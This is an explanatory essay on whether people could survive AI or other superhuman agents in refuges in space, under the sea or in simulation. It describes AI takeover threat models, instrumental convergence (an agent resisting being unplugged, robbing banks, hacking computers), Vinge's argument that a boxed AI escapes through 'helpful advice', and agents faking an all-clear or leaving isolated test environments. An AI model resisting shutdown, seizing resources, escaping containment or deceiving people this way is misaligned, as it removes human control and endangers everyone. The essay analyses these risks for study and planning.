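# Refuges from more capable agents: space, undersea and simulated habitats

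## What a refuge is, and what it would protect against

A refuge from more capable agents is a place where some people might keep living after entities far more capable than humans, and not friendly to them, take control of the places where most people live. The question is whether anyone could survive by going where those entities are not: into space, under the sea, or into a simulated world.

The idea has no known founding text or school. Different people have proposed different versions, and the best known is probably Elon Musk's plan for a self-sustaining city on Mars. Some of these people are transhumanists. They hold that people may, and on most versions of the view should, use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. This view is optimistic, but it also gives cause for worry, because if people can build or become something much greater than human, those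 who stay as they are will have to share the world with it.

### Who the other party is

An advanced agent is any goal-directed entity far more capable than present humans. It could be an AI, an enhanced human, an alien or an upload, which is a mind copied from a human brain and run as software. Nobody can make an upload today. An upload could be an agent that people flee or one of the people fleeing.

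Superintelligence is a stronger term, for an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field. An early source of worry about it is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that technology would allow superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Some of these routes start with people, so the agents to fear may be former people. Vinge did not find this reassuring, because he thought a mind built from nothing might turn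 out kinder than one derived from humans, with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

Vinge also distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-level mind that runs very fast. At a million times human speed (Vinge's figure), it would get through about 2,700 years of thought in one day. A strongly superhuman mind is different in kind. Vinge compares the gap to that between dogs and humans, since a thousand years of dog thought might never produce one human insight. People in a refuge could at least imagine the plans of a mind that was merely fast, and although it would have far more time to plan than they did, thinking faster would not make its ships and drills move faster. Neither limit can be assumed for a strongly superhuman mind.

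An agent does not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, and could defeat humanity if they coordinated.

### Four things that "predation" can mean

Predation here means that a more capable agent destroys or uses up people, or what they live on, for its own ends, whether or not it is hostile. The term covers four different situations, and a defence that works in one may be useless in another.

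Deliberate extermination is the threat most people picture. The agent has a goal concerning humans that killing them would satisfy. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes one way this could happen. Humans are a conspicuous feature of an AI's training, so an AI whose training went wrong might end up with strange preferences about them in particular. Such an agent has a reason to keep looking for survivors. This makes it a pursuer, an advanced agent that actively looks for people who have retreated.

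An agent could also kill people it has no feelings about because of what they might do later. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* gives the example of humans who go on to create other AIs. The danger from such an agent depends on how capable the people are. A few thousand people with hand tools on a remote island are no rival to it, and AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports that some forecasters think an AI might not bother with them, at least as long as they do not start rebuilding civilisation. However, most designers of refuges want them for rebuilding civilisation.

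In the case of consumption, the agent wants matter and energy, and people are in the way. It need not hate or fear them. AISafety.info's examples include capturing all the sun's energy, covering the Earth with data centres and factories whose waste heat scorches the surface, and taking the planets apart for raw materials. Hiding from this agent doesn't help, because it is not looking for anyone. A refuge's safety depends on whether the agent's construction reaches it.

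Economic displacement is the mildest of the four and the closest to ordinary experience. Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until true technological unemployment came. If machines do every job for less, and whoever runs them outbids everyone else for land, power and water, people who work for a living can no longer support themselves, even though nobody has attacked them. A community that feeds itself could perhaps survive this if it owns its land and energy and someone still enforces its title to them.

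How much each of these threats matters is guesswork, but Redwood Research's notes give estimates for the violent ones. Assuming a takeover by misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act egregiously against their developers' intentions, the notes put extinction through industrial expansion at 15%, through an active wish to kill at 4%, and through the takeover itself, or killing people to hold on to power, at about 5%. The total is around 25%. Their author calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures deserve little trust. Still, if the proportions are roughly right, more than half of the extinction risk comes from agents that would not be trying to kill anyone. A refuge's safety would then depend less on how well it is hidden than one might think, and more on whether the agents want to build there.

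### Why agents with different goals might do the same things

The usual reason to expect such behaviour from an agent whose goals nobody knows is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gather resources and remove threats. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) used the example of a chess-playing robot, which he developed further in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). The robot's only goal is to win games. It can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, permanently if they persist. Money and computing power would help it win, so it also has a reason to rob banks and break into computers. Its goal doesn't include harming anyone, but gives it no reason to avoid harm either. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that some instrumental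 aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a limited goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

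A problem for anyone planning a refuge in space is that the agent would also have a reason to leave the Earth. Omohundro points out that most resources are in space and that an agent gains by being first into any region. Bostrom expects a superintelligence without rivals to send self-copying probes in all directions at some fraction of the speed of light.

Philosophers dispute how much the thesis establishes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom slides from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help nearly everyone, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things as well. Predicting catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds no good argument for that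 claim, formal or informal. Some of his evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible reasons. Such a reply is little evidence of what an agent with real power would do. But his logical objection does not depend on it, because power can be useful to an agent that would not pursue it regardless of everything else.

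In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis mathematically. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and represents ignorance about its goals by drawing its utilities at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A toy case with three possible outcomes shows why this favours power. One door leads to the first outcome, and a second door leads to a free choice between the other two. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent takes the second door two times in three. If the second door led to a choice among 99 outcomes instead of two, the agent would take it 99 times in 100.

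Most real choices are less lopsided. Tarsney proves that no notion of power which agents generally have reason to pursue can rank every pair of options, so in many situations the thesis predicts nothing. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Those are the agents that matter here, since few people would move to the seabed to escape anything weaker. (One should remember that real agents get their goals from training or evolution, and neither is much like a random draw.)

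Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI which is unsure of beating humanity has less reason to fight and more reason to cooperate. Let p be the AI's chance of winning, and let W, L and C be the values it gets from winning, losing and cooperating. Fighting is better for it only if pW + (1 − p)L is greater than C. For example, if W = 1, L = 0 and C = 0.6, it needs a better than 60% chance of winning. The risk to people therefore rises as p approaches 1, when they also have the least to bargain with.

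### What sets a refuge apart

A refuge is a place that people set apart and supply so that some of them survive there when people elsewhere do not. Common usage is looser, and the entry *Refuges* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, lists "bunkers" and "shelters" as synonyms. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, uses the word roughly for a place designed to be especially likely to survive a catastrophe and to aid recovery. Recovery may never be possible against an advanced agent, so survival alone has to count as success.

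A settlement is a place where people live for any reason, and it may depend on other places. A Moon mining base that imports its spare parts is a settlement, and it fails soon after its suppliers do. It could become a refuge with enough extra equipment. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, suggest saving money by adding refuges to space missions that would fly anyway for science, politics or commerce.

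A bunker is for waiting out a disaster. Beckstead reports that Switzerland's 300,000 communal bunkers hold four and a half months of food, and that one private firm offers shelters for stays of six months to five years. Stays of this length make sense for a danger that fades, such as fallout, but an agent that had taken over the surface would not necessarily become less dangerous with time.

An archive keeps information or biological material, but no living people. Vivos, an American shelter company, planned a store of frozen sperm and eggs for its sites, which would be useless unless somebody survived to open it. A brain scan on a disk is also an archive until someone runs it. Once it runs, the person in it depends on the host, meaning the hardware that runs a simulated world and whoever controls that hardware.

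Confinement isolates the agent rather than the people. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed keeping superhuman AIs behind physical barriers or rules, so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge thought this hopeless. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a narrow data link to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Part of this argument does not apply to people in a refuge, because they want no advice from the agent and can cut the link. But they are worse off than the agent's captors in another way, because they have given up the rest of the world, which the captors would still hold.

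### The conditions a refuge must meet

Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will occur, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when others could not. With an advanced agent on the other side, the conditions for survival are these:

1. People get there in time.
2. They can live there.
3. The agent does not reach them, or could reach them and does not attack.
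4. All of this lasts.

Vinge expected the arrival of superhuman intelligence to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers who caused it, and he could not say whether the aftermath would take months or days. A refuge that people enter only after a warning may well be empty when it is needed, which is one reason Baum and colleagues want people living inside all the time.

A refuge must be self-sufficient, able to keep people alive and its equipment working without outside supplies. Baum and colleagues set a stricter standard, surface independence, which means that the refuge can work cut off from the air, water and food of the Earth's surface. A refuge underground, in water or in space could meet this standard, but each way of supplying food has drawbacks. Stored food takes up space that people need. Growing plants also freshens the air but may make the refuge depend on the surface again.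 Making food chemically takes less energy than growing plants, but the meals are less pleasant. An underground refuge must also get rid of its waste heat to avoid overheating.

People can meet the third condition in either of two ways. They can use distance, speed or concealment to stay out of a more capable agent's reach, or they can rely on toleration, where the agent could reach them but leaves them alone. A simulated world provides neither by itself, because the hardware running it is still somewhere in physical space.

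The longer a refuge has to last, the less likely it is to survive. If the agent has a 1% chance of finding and destroying a given refuge in any year, the refuge has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. Building more refuges helps a great deal if they fail independently. With ten, the chance that at least one lasts the century is about 99%. The danger is common-cause failure, in which one thing defeats several refuges at once. If the ten share a design, and the method that finds one also finds the other nine in the same year, the chance that at least one lasts the century falls back to 37%.

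## Why a shelter from disasters may not be a shelter from an opponent

Most of the argument for refuges comes from research on disasters such as nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. It has five premises:

1. Some catastrophes would kill people in most places but not everywhere, because some places are less exposed than others.
2. People can build a place that is far less exposed than usual and live there without outside help.
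3. A small group could carry on the species.
4. The danger eventually passes, or the group can keep going for as long as it lasts.
5. Several refuges are unlikely to fail together, so building more of them makes it likely that at least one survives.

The number of people a species needs to survive does not depend on what they are hiding from, but the other premises are all harder to defend when the threat is an advanced agent.

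### What the disaster researchers recommend

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Hanson (2007) models mathematically when a refuge would help. He assumes that the severity of many kinds of disaster follows a power law, so the chance that a disaster's severity exceeds some level s in a given period is ks^(−α), where k is a constant. A low α means that very large events are not much rarer than small ones. For deaths in war he uses an α of 0.41, so a war ten times as severe is only about 2.6 times less likely.

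No data exist on events that kill most of humanity, so Hanson compares two guesses about them. The first is that everyone is about equally vulnerable, so a strong enough disaster kills everyone and a slightly weaker one leaves many people alive. This puts the chance of extinction at about one in a thousand per year. The second is that people differ a lot in vulnerability. For this case he uses the formula 1/D = 1/S + 1/T, where D is the number of deaths, S is the severity of the disaster and T is the total population. Half the people die when S equals T, and 99% die when S is 99 times T. Under this guess, the chance of a disaster and social collapse that together kill everyone is less than one in three million per year.

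A refuge makes a few people much less vulnerable than the rest, so it is useful only against disasters in which vulnerability can vary. Hanson assumes that 100 people living close together could carry on the species, since groups of about 70 seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas. He puts the chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people at one in 500,000 per year, about six times the chance of one that leaves nobody. In most of these cases, then, somebody survives but too few do, and a refuge could make the difference. (Hanson calls the analysis very crude, and the numbers are only as good as the power law.)

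He imagines well-stocked secret rooms deep in a mine, with some way to watch the surface and keep others out. A hundred people cannot run an industrial society, so he would fill the rooms with working hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. He expects their descendants to regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. He discusses disasters such as wars, plagues, earthquakes and hurricanes, but not AI.

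Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, is more concerned with catastrophes that nobody has foreseen. No one can design for a specific threat they haven't foreseen, so he borrows the idea of safety barriers from engineering. Engineers use several barriers, each strong enough to prevent failure by itself, and make them as different as possible so that whatever breaks one won't necessarily break the next. Jebari's proposed barrier against extinction is an underground refuge for about 150 people aged 18 to 40. A government would draft them at random, as it drafts jurors, and replace them every year or so. They would grow food indoors, using power from a small nuclear reactor that can run for 30 years without refueling. People would live there all the time, because anyone who entered after a pandemic began might already be infected.

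Jebari thinks such a refuge would cost far less than a colony in space. He compares it to a large nuclear submarine, which has a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the refuge would cost a small fraction of the $700 billion he estimates for a Moon colony of 80 people. He does not discuss AI either. He mentions an attack by extraterrestrials only in a list with asteroid impacts and nuclear war, as a source of radiation from which people could shelter underground. This treats an opponent as a physical hazard and leaves out everything it might do after the first attack.

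Besides surface independence, Baum and colleagues want a refuge to be secret, easy enough to reach and able to monitor the outside world. Their summary recommends such refuges for a range of global catastrophes and does not single out AI. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *Futures* that also contained work on AI as a threat. In *Introduction*, the issue's editorial, Baum and Tonn (2015) describe the AI papers and the refuge papers separately. They conclude that surface-independent refuges may be feasible but do not say whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

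Beckstead goes through the catastrophes other writers have proposed and finds few in which people in a refuge would be the only survivors. Earthquakes and hurricanes leave too many people alive for a refuge to matter. Climate change and supernovae damage the environment for so long that waiting underground is little help. That leaves pandemics engineered to kill everyone, and cobalt bombs, which are nuclear weapons built to spread long-lasting radiation. Even in these cases, Beckstead doubts that the only survivors would be people in refuges, partly because more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already live in isolation. He thinks refuges are most promising for global food crises and social collapse, where they might keep a well-supplied group together while survivors elsewhere struggled to organise.

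Among these writers, only Beckstead considers runaway AI directly. He puts it with alien invasion in a class he calls "overkill", because such powerful hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". He gives no further argument, and his reason does not apply to an agent that is not hostile. Still, there are good reasons to think that a refuge built for disasters would do badly against an opponent.

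### How an opponent differs from a disaster

The enemies that designers of disaster refuges consider are other survivors. Hanson worries that desperate people might loot a refuge, and Jebari wants the location to be a state secret and the door to seal from inside. Looters are no more capable than the people they rob, and they are probably hungrier and less organised. A hidden entrance and a strong door could be enough to stop them, but would be poor protection against an advanced agent, which can search much better, can adapt its methods to the defence, and may still be there when the people come out.

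A remote mine is safe from nuclear war because the missiles are aimed at cities and military bases. An opponent pursuing the survivors targets them wherever they are and, unlike an asteroid, can keep searching for those it missed. If each search has a 10% chance of finding a refuge, independently of the others, the refuge has only about a 10% chance of escaping 22 searches.

Even a well-hidden refuge leaves evidence. Under Jebari's plan, replacing 150 people a year for 30 years would produce about 4,500 former residents, in addition to the builders, suppliers and officials who knew about the place. A government might keep the refuge secret from looters, but it would have more trouble hiding it from an agent that could read its records and listen to its staff. Keeping the same residents for life would reduce the number of people who know, but Jebari proposes rotation because he thinks it would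 be very hard to find anyone willing to live there permanently.

A disaster also does not respond to what people do about it. Filtering fallout out of the air does not make it more likely to enter the water supply. The COVID-19 pandemic shows how much this can help a refuge. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a case study in which Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams count China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of the pandemic. China is hardly remote, so the case suggests that a refuge against disease need not be on an island or under the sea. But while a virus can evolve ways round a defence, an agent might also search the border rules for an exception or persuade an official to let it through.

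Some safety features could help the agent. Jebari suggests a temporary lock that would close the refuge automatically at some sign of global catastrophe, perhaps a dramatic fall in the stock market. An agent that knew about the lock could keep the markets stable until it was ready to act. Engineers' safety margins have a similar weakness. If calculations show that a bridge can hold 100 tons, engineers may limit it to 50 or 10 in case the calculations are wrong. This works for ordinary traffic, but an opponent would look for the weakest beam.

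People in a refuge need to know when it is safe to leave, so Baum and colleagues include monitoring among the qualities of a good refuge. Monitoring is harder with an advanced agent outside, because the messages that reach the refuge, including an all-clear, may come from the agent. People who refuse to listen avoid being deceived but cannot tell whether the danger is over.

The danger from an advanced agent may never end. Cobalt-60, the radioactive material from a cobalt bomb, has a half-life of 5.26 years, so about a thousandth of it is left after 53 years, and people with enough food could wait that long. But an advanced agent may well be stronger by then. If the residents come out to farm, they become much easier to see, and Hanson's 20,000 years of recovery would all take place in view of the agent. To have an even chance of lasting that long, the survivors would need a yearly risk of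 destruction of about one in 29,000.

The occupants could instead stay inside permanently. They would have to replace the reactor after 30 years, and eventually everything else, but Hanson thinks their population would be too small to support industry. A few decades of self-sufficiency is enough to survive a temporary disaster, but a permanent refuge would have to keep making its own spare parts and the machines that make them.

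How much each of these differences matters depends on the agent. If the agent only wants minerals, the refuge's only problem is that the digging may last a very long time.

### When one cause defeats every refuge

Building many refuges, in the hope that the agent misses one, helps if they fail independently but doesn't protect against a single cause that makes them all fail. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point about settlements on other planets in *The Precipice* (2020).

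Ord thinks that risks differ a great deal in how correlated they are across planets. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes him as saying that disease, war and tyranny are correlated, so that one planet's misfortune makes the same misfortune somewhat more likely on the others. He describes two other risks as "almost completely correlated". One is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. The other is unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level whose goals conflict with people's.

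A simple model shows what this does to a plan with many refuges. Let c be the chance that the agent can defeat every refuge. If it cannot, let each refuge fail independently with probability p. With N refuges, the chance of losing all of them is

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)p^N.

Suppose there are ten refuges. Let c be the chance that all ten are lost together, and p the chance that each is lost independently if they aren't. If p is 0.5 and c is 0, the chance of losing all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If c is 0.9, it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5^10, or about 90%. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows what c would be for any real agent.

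| Chance that the agent can defeat every refuge (c) | All fail: 1 refuge | All fail: 3 refuges | All fail: 10 refuges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 21.3% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 56.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91.3% | 90.0% |

Suppose there is a probability c that one agent can defeat every refuge, and that each refuge otherwise has an independent 50% chance of surviving. The chance that anyone survives then cannot exceed 1 − c, however many refuges there are. When c is 0.9, going from one refuge to ten raises the chance of survival from 5% to almost 10%, but going from ten to a thousand adds almost nothing. Reducing c to 0.8 would double the chance to almost 20%. Once there are about ten refuges, a planner should therefore stop adding more and work on whatever would let one agent defeat them all.

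Jebari's advice about barriers applies here. One break-in could compromise ten bunkers that share a supplier, a computer system and a list of residents. A bunker, a ship and a space habitat built by different people in different ways have less in common. But their builders would have to guess which differences matter against an opponent that may understand all three better than they do.

*Space settlement and the time of perils* makes the reasonable objection to Ord on AI that transmitting a misaligned AI to another world takes a recipient as well as a sender, whereas vacuum collapse needs nobody's cooperation. A settlement that accepts no software from outside would block this route, which should make c smaller. It would not stop an agent that sends machines, which need no recipient. The objection is therefore strongest while the agent can copy itself over a network but cannot yet build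 spacecraft.

The model also treats c as fixed, but c may rise with the number of refuges, because more refuges mean more builders, more purchases and more people who could reveal information. Suppose that each refuge adds a 5% chance of exposing the whole network, and that p is still 0.5. The chance that at least one refuge survives is then 0.95^N × (1 − 0.5^N). This is 48% with one refuge, peaks at 76% with four, and falls to 60% with ten. The 5% is invented, but the example shows that building more refuges can make everyone less safe when the threat is an opponent rather than an asteroid.

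### What real predators do to prey in refuges

Ecologists also use the word "refuge" for a place where prey can escape a predator, and they have tested such places in experiments. The results can only be an analogy, because the mites and microbes studied don't plan their searches and the prey didn't build anything.

The Russian biologist Georgy Gause reported the classic case in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He put *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in a test tube with *Didinium*, a single-celled predator that eats it. In clear liquid, the predators ate all the prey and then starved. In tubes with sediment at the bottom, some of the prey stayed in the sediment, where the predators did not follow them. The predators ate the rest and starved, and the surviving prey then left the sediment and multiplied.

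Hanson's mine is supposed to work in much the same way. People wait in a place that the danger does not enter and come out when it ends. In the test tube, though, the danger ended because the predators had nothing else to eat. An AI that runs on electricity does not starve when it runs out of people. The word "predation" is most misleading here, because in nature scarce prey usually means fewer predators, which gives the last survivors some relief. An agent that destroys people because of what they might do, or because it wants their land, gets no weaker as their number falls.

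The American entomologist Carl Huffaker published a more elaborate experiment in 1958, using one species of mite that feeds on oranges and another that eats the first. In simple arrangements, the predators wiped out their prey and then died out. Huffaker then built a larger and more complicated layout, with barriers of petroleum jelly that slowed the predators and small posts from which the prey could drift away on threads of silk. There the two species coexisted for three cycles of growth and decline. No orange was safe for long, but the prey survived because they reached new oranges before the predators did.

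The equivalent for people would be to found new settlements faster than the agent destroys old ones. They would start at a disadvantage, because humans take about twenty years to grow up and a machine can copy its software in minutes. The prey mites were also better at travelling than their predators, whereas people would probably be worse at it than an advanced agent.

Isolation has protected some animals for a very long time. Rising seas separated Wrangel Island from north-eastern Siberia, and woolly mammoths lived there until about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after they had disappeared from most of the mainland. A genetic study by Marianne Dehasque and colleagues (2024) suggests that the herd began with at most eight animals and grew to 200 or 300, which is mildly encouraging for small refuges. Nobody knows why the herd died out. The oldest known traces of people on the island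 are some centuries younger than the last mammoths, so hunters may never have found them.

Steller's sea cow, a huge, slow relative of the manatee, once lived along much of the North Pacific coast, but by the eighteenth century it survived mainly around the uninhabited Commander Islands, east of Kamchatka. Distance protected it there until people had ships that could make the trip. In 1741 Vitus Bering's expedition ran aground on the islands, and its naturalist, Georg Steller, described the animal. Fur hunters followed, and by about 1768 the sea cow was extinct.

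The hunters who killed the sea cows had come for sea otter fur, and they ate the sea cows because the animals were large and easy to kill. A refuge in space could be in the same position if an agent arrived to mine the asteroid next to it.

### Leaving Earth, and the claim that nowhere is safe

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, considered escape from Earth in his 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves out of control. He wrote that serious people were already suggesting that humans leave Earth as soon as possible and colonise the galaxy with self-copying probes. If the technologists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were right about how quickly machines would advance, people might have to leave by the middle of this century.

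Joy's first objection was moral. Most people would stay behind, and he asked who would take responsibility for them. He also objected that those who left might take their problems with them, or find later that the problems had followed. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies at all.

Settlers could take the problem with them even if nothing pursued them. On an airless world they would need a great deal of automation to stay alive, and they might use it to build the kind of agent they had left Earth to avoid. They could forbid such research, but they would have to enforce this small-scale relinquishment for as long as the settlement lasted.

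On the EA Forum, a writer using the name A. Nobody makes a stronger claim, that nobody would survive an AGI that wanted humanity dead. The essay, which is mainly about billionaires with bunkers, argues that a bunker depends on outside labour and supplies that the AGI would have cut off, and that the owner would have no habitable world to return to. It also argues that the AGI would act before any refuge became independent, and that it would have any existing record of where someone might be hiding. Finally, it argues that the AGI would have a reason to kill even the last few people, because they might eventually recover and threaten it, and a rational agent would not accept even a 0.000001% risk that it could remove.

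The points about supplies and timing are good and apply to agents much weaker than the one in the essay. A bunker that depends on deliveries fails when the deliveries stop, even if nobody is looking for it. The argument about tiny risks is less secure. Let q be the chance that the survivors eventually defeat the agent, V what the agent would lose if they did, and K what it would give up to find and kill them. Hunting them is worthwhile only if qV is greater than K. If q is 0.000001%, V has to be more than 100 million times K. An agent that hopes to own a galaxy might have that much to lose. But another AI, or a fault in its own systems, could easily be a bigger danger to it than a few people in a mine, and it might do better to put the same effort into those threats. The essay says elsewhere that small off-grid groups would pose no long-term threat, because an AGI could simply wait for their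 technology to decay.

A. Nobody also asked ChatGPT whether anyone could survive, and it said no. The answer adds little, because the prompt specified an AGI that was trying to kill every human.

The main reply to both writers is that they assume a very capable pursuer. A. Nobody's AGI has already predicted every human plan, and the dangers that follow Joy's settlers must be able to cross space and have some reason to do so. If an agent has these abilities and wants everyone dead, c is close to 1 and more refuges will not help. This does not apply to an agent that has taken the cities but still depends on human factories, or to one that does not care whether a few people are left. A refuge might at least gain some time against the first of these, but the extra time helps only if the agent is more likely to fail than to grow stronger.

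## Distance: the Moon, Mars and habitats in space

Elon Musk's planned city on Mars would rely on distance to keep people safe. The best-known objection to it came in 2012 from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, while he was touring the factory of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. According to a 2023 New York Times history of OpenAI, as retold by Gizmodo Australia, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists and wipe them out there too. Musk reportedly had no reply. Soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind, hoping for some say in how AI developed.

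The investor Peter Thiel, who also put money into DeepMind, told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that Musk took years to absorb the remark. By Thiel's account, Musk no longer sees space as a refuge and has said "There's nowhere to go" (UnHerd, 2025). But Musk wrote on X on 25 July 2026 that he had "always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars" (quoted in Basenor's *Musk on Mars*, 2026). Thiel's version is second-hand, and the merits of the plan don't depend on whose account is correct.

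Musk also answered the objection itself. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Огромное расстояние до Марса = карантин от пандемии* (2026), reports his view that a permanent settlement on Mars would lower the risk of extinction without removing it. The journey takes about six months, which acts as a quarantine against a pandemic. Mars is also 4 to 20 light-minutes away, so people might be able to stop a computer virus or an AI attack even if it travelled at the speed of light. (He added that this is not his main reason for going, and that exploration inspires him more.)

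### What the light delay hinders

Light travels about 300,000 km per second. Mars is about 55 million km from Earth at its closest and 401 million km at its farthest, so a signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to get there. Musk gave the same range in 2017 (Fortune, 2017).

This light lag is a real obstacle to controlling anything on Mars from Earth, and Musk's argument is strongest where an AI has to do that. An AI steering a digger by radio would see a rock several minutes after the digger hit it, and its order to stop would take just as long to arrive. The lag can also slow a break-in to a computer, because an attacker often has to read the response to one attempt before choosing the next. If a break-in takes 1,000 such exchanges and Mars is at its farthest, the waiting alone takes a month, during which a technician on Mars may notice something odd and unplug the machine.

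Both the delay and the travel time grow with distance. In the table below, the travel times to the Moon and Mars are from PJ Media's *Musk Shifts Gears* (2026). Those for the outer planets are from *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) by Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who calculates them for the simplest fuel-saving route.

| Destination | One-way signal | Journey from Earth | Waiting time for 1,000 exchanges |
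| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2 to 5 days | 43 minutes |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 9 months | 4 to 31 days |
| Moons of Jupiter | 35 to 52 minutes | 2.7 years | 49 to 72 days |
| Moons of Saturn | 71 to 88 minutes | 6.1 years | 99 to 122 days |

An agent that plans ahead needs fewer exchanges. A mind running at Vinge's million times human speed would have about 84 years of thinking time in the 44 minutes between a question and its answer, and could use it to prepare for a great many possible answers. It could also send hostile software that makes its own decisions on arrival, and the distance to Earth would no longer slow that software down once it was running on Mars. NASA already does something like this on a modest scale with its Mars rovers, which carry out batches of commands without anyone steering.

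The delay gives the colony no extra warning, because it holds up news from Earth as much as it holds up an attack. Suppose the agent takes over Earth at time 0 and transmits its attack to Mars at time s. If the delay is L, news of the takeover arrives at time L and the attack at time s + L, so the colony's warning is s, however far away Mars is. A careful agent would transmit before it did anything visible on Earth, and the colony would then have no warning.

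The delay also does not protect against an agent that is already on Mars. Musk plans for robots to build the settlement before people move in. Vesti.bg's *Те нямат семейства*, relaying the New York Post, quotes Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, who expects the robots' AI to run on central computers, for which SpaceX wants to launch 100,000 satellites, rather than inside each robot. If a Mars settlement copied this arrangement, one computing system would run most of the machinery, probably including the air supply, and the colonists would have to trust that system or keep it contained. In 2026 AI developers reported that agents had left test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

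### Travel time as a quarantine

The six-month trip to Mars is a good quarantine against most diseases. If a passenger boards with a virus that causes symptoms within a few weeks, the people on the ship will know long before they land, and the colony can refuse to let them in. An infection that causes no symptoms for years could still get through. An island on Earth that turns away every visitor has much of the same protection, but Mars has the advantage that nobody can arrive there by accident.

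Software has no incubation period that colonists could wait out, because a program hidden in a ship's navigation computer can stay dormant for six months or sixty years. A program can also reach the colony by radio while the link is open.

Travel time does give a Mars colony warning of an attack by spacecraft, because news travels much faster than ships. If the agent launches a ship on the day it takes over Earth, the colony can hear of the takeover within 22 minutes and has about six months to prepare. Low-fuel trips to Mars are possible only about every 26 months, when the planets line up. An agent that had just missed an alignment and wanted to save fuel might take 32 months to arrive.

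But an agent willing to use more fuel and more powerful rockets can leave at other times and arrive sooner. NASA's New Horizons probe crossed the orbit of Mars 78 days after its launch in 2006. It could go that fast partly because it was small and did not have to stop. A machine also needs no food or air and much less protection than a person. By Turyshev's figures, a person breathes about 0.84 kg of oxygen a day, or roughly 150 kg on a six-month journey without recycling, and also needs food, water and radiation shielding.

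A hostile ship might not have to land either. On the usual fuel-saving route, a ship that did not brake would hit Mars at about 5.7 km per second. At that speed, the impact of a 100-tonne ship would release as much energy as 390 tonnes of TNT, even without explosives on board. The colonists could track the ship for months, but if they depended on deliveries from Earth, they might not be able to tell it from a supply ship until it failed to slow down.

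### What it would cost to cut the link

The colony could refuse all signals and cargo from Earth. This would stop hostile software from arriving by radio or in a shipment, but it would not stop an uninvited ship. How long the colonists could live like that depends on what they still need from Earth.

Switching off the radio would be the smaller sacrifice. They would lose software updates, specialist advice, remote help with repairs and medical care, and any news of whether Earth was safe. A compromise would be to accept only plain text, which people read and no computer runs. This makes an attack harder, but text can still persuade, and the agent might have written it. (Vinge's prisoner needed nothing more than "helpful advice" to get out.)

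Refusing cargo is far more dangerous. Turyshev gives a formula for how long a colony's supply of an item lasts without imports. If the colony has a usable stock S, needs at least S_min, and loses a net D each year, the supply lasts (S − S_min)/D years. A colony that has 500 electronic controllers for its air and water systems, needs at least 100, and loses 80 a year can last five years. It may have enough food for twenty, but the first essential item to run out sets the limit. The margin is thin even in peacetime, because ships arrive every 26 months and one missed delivery means 52 months between arrivals.

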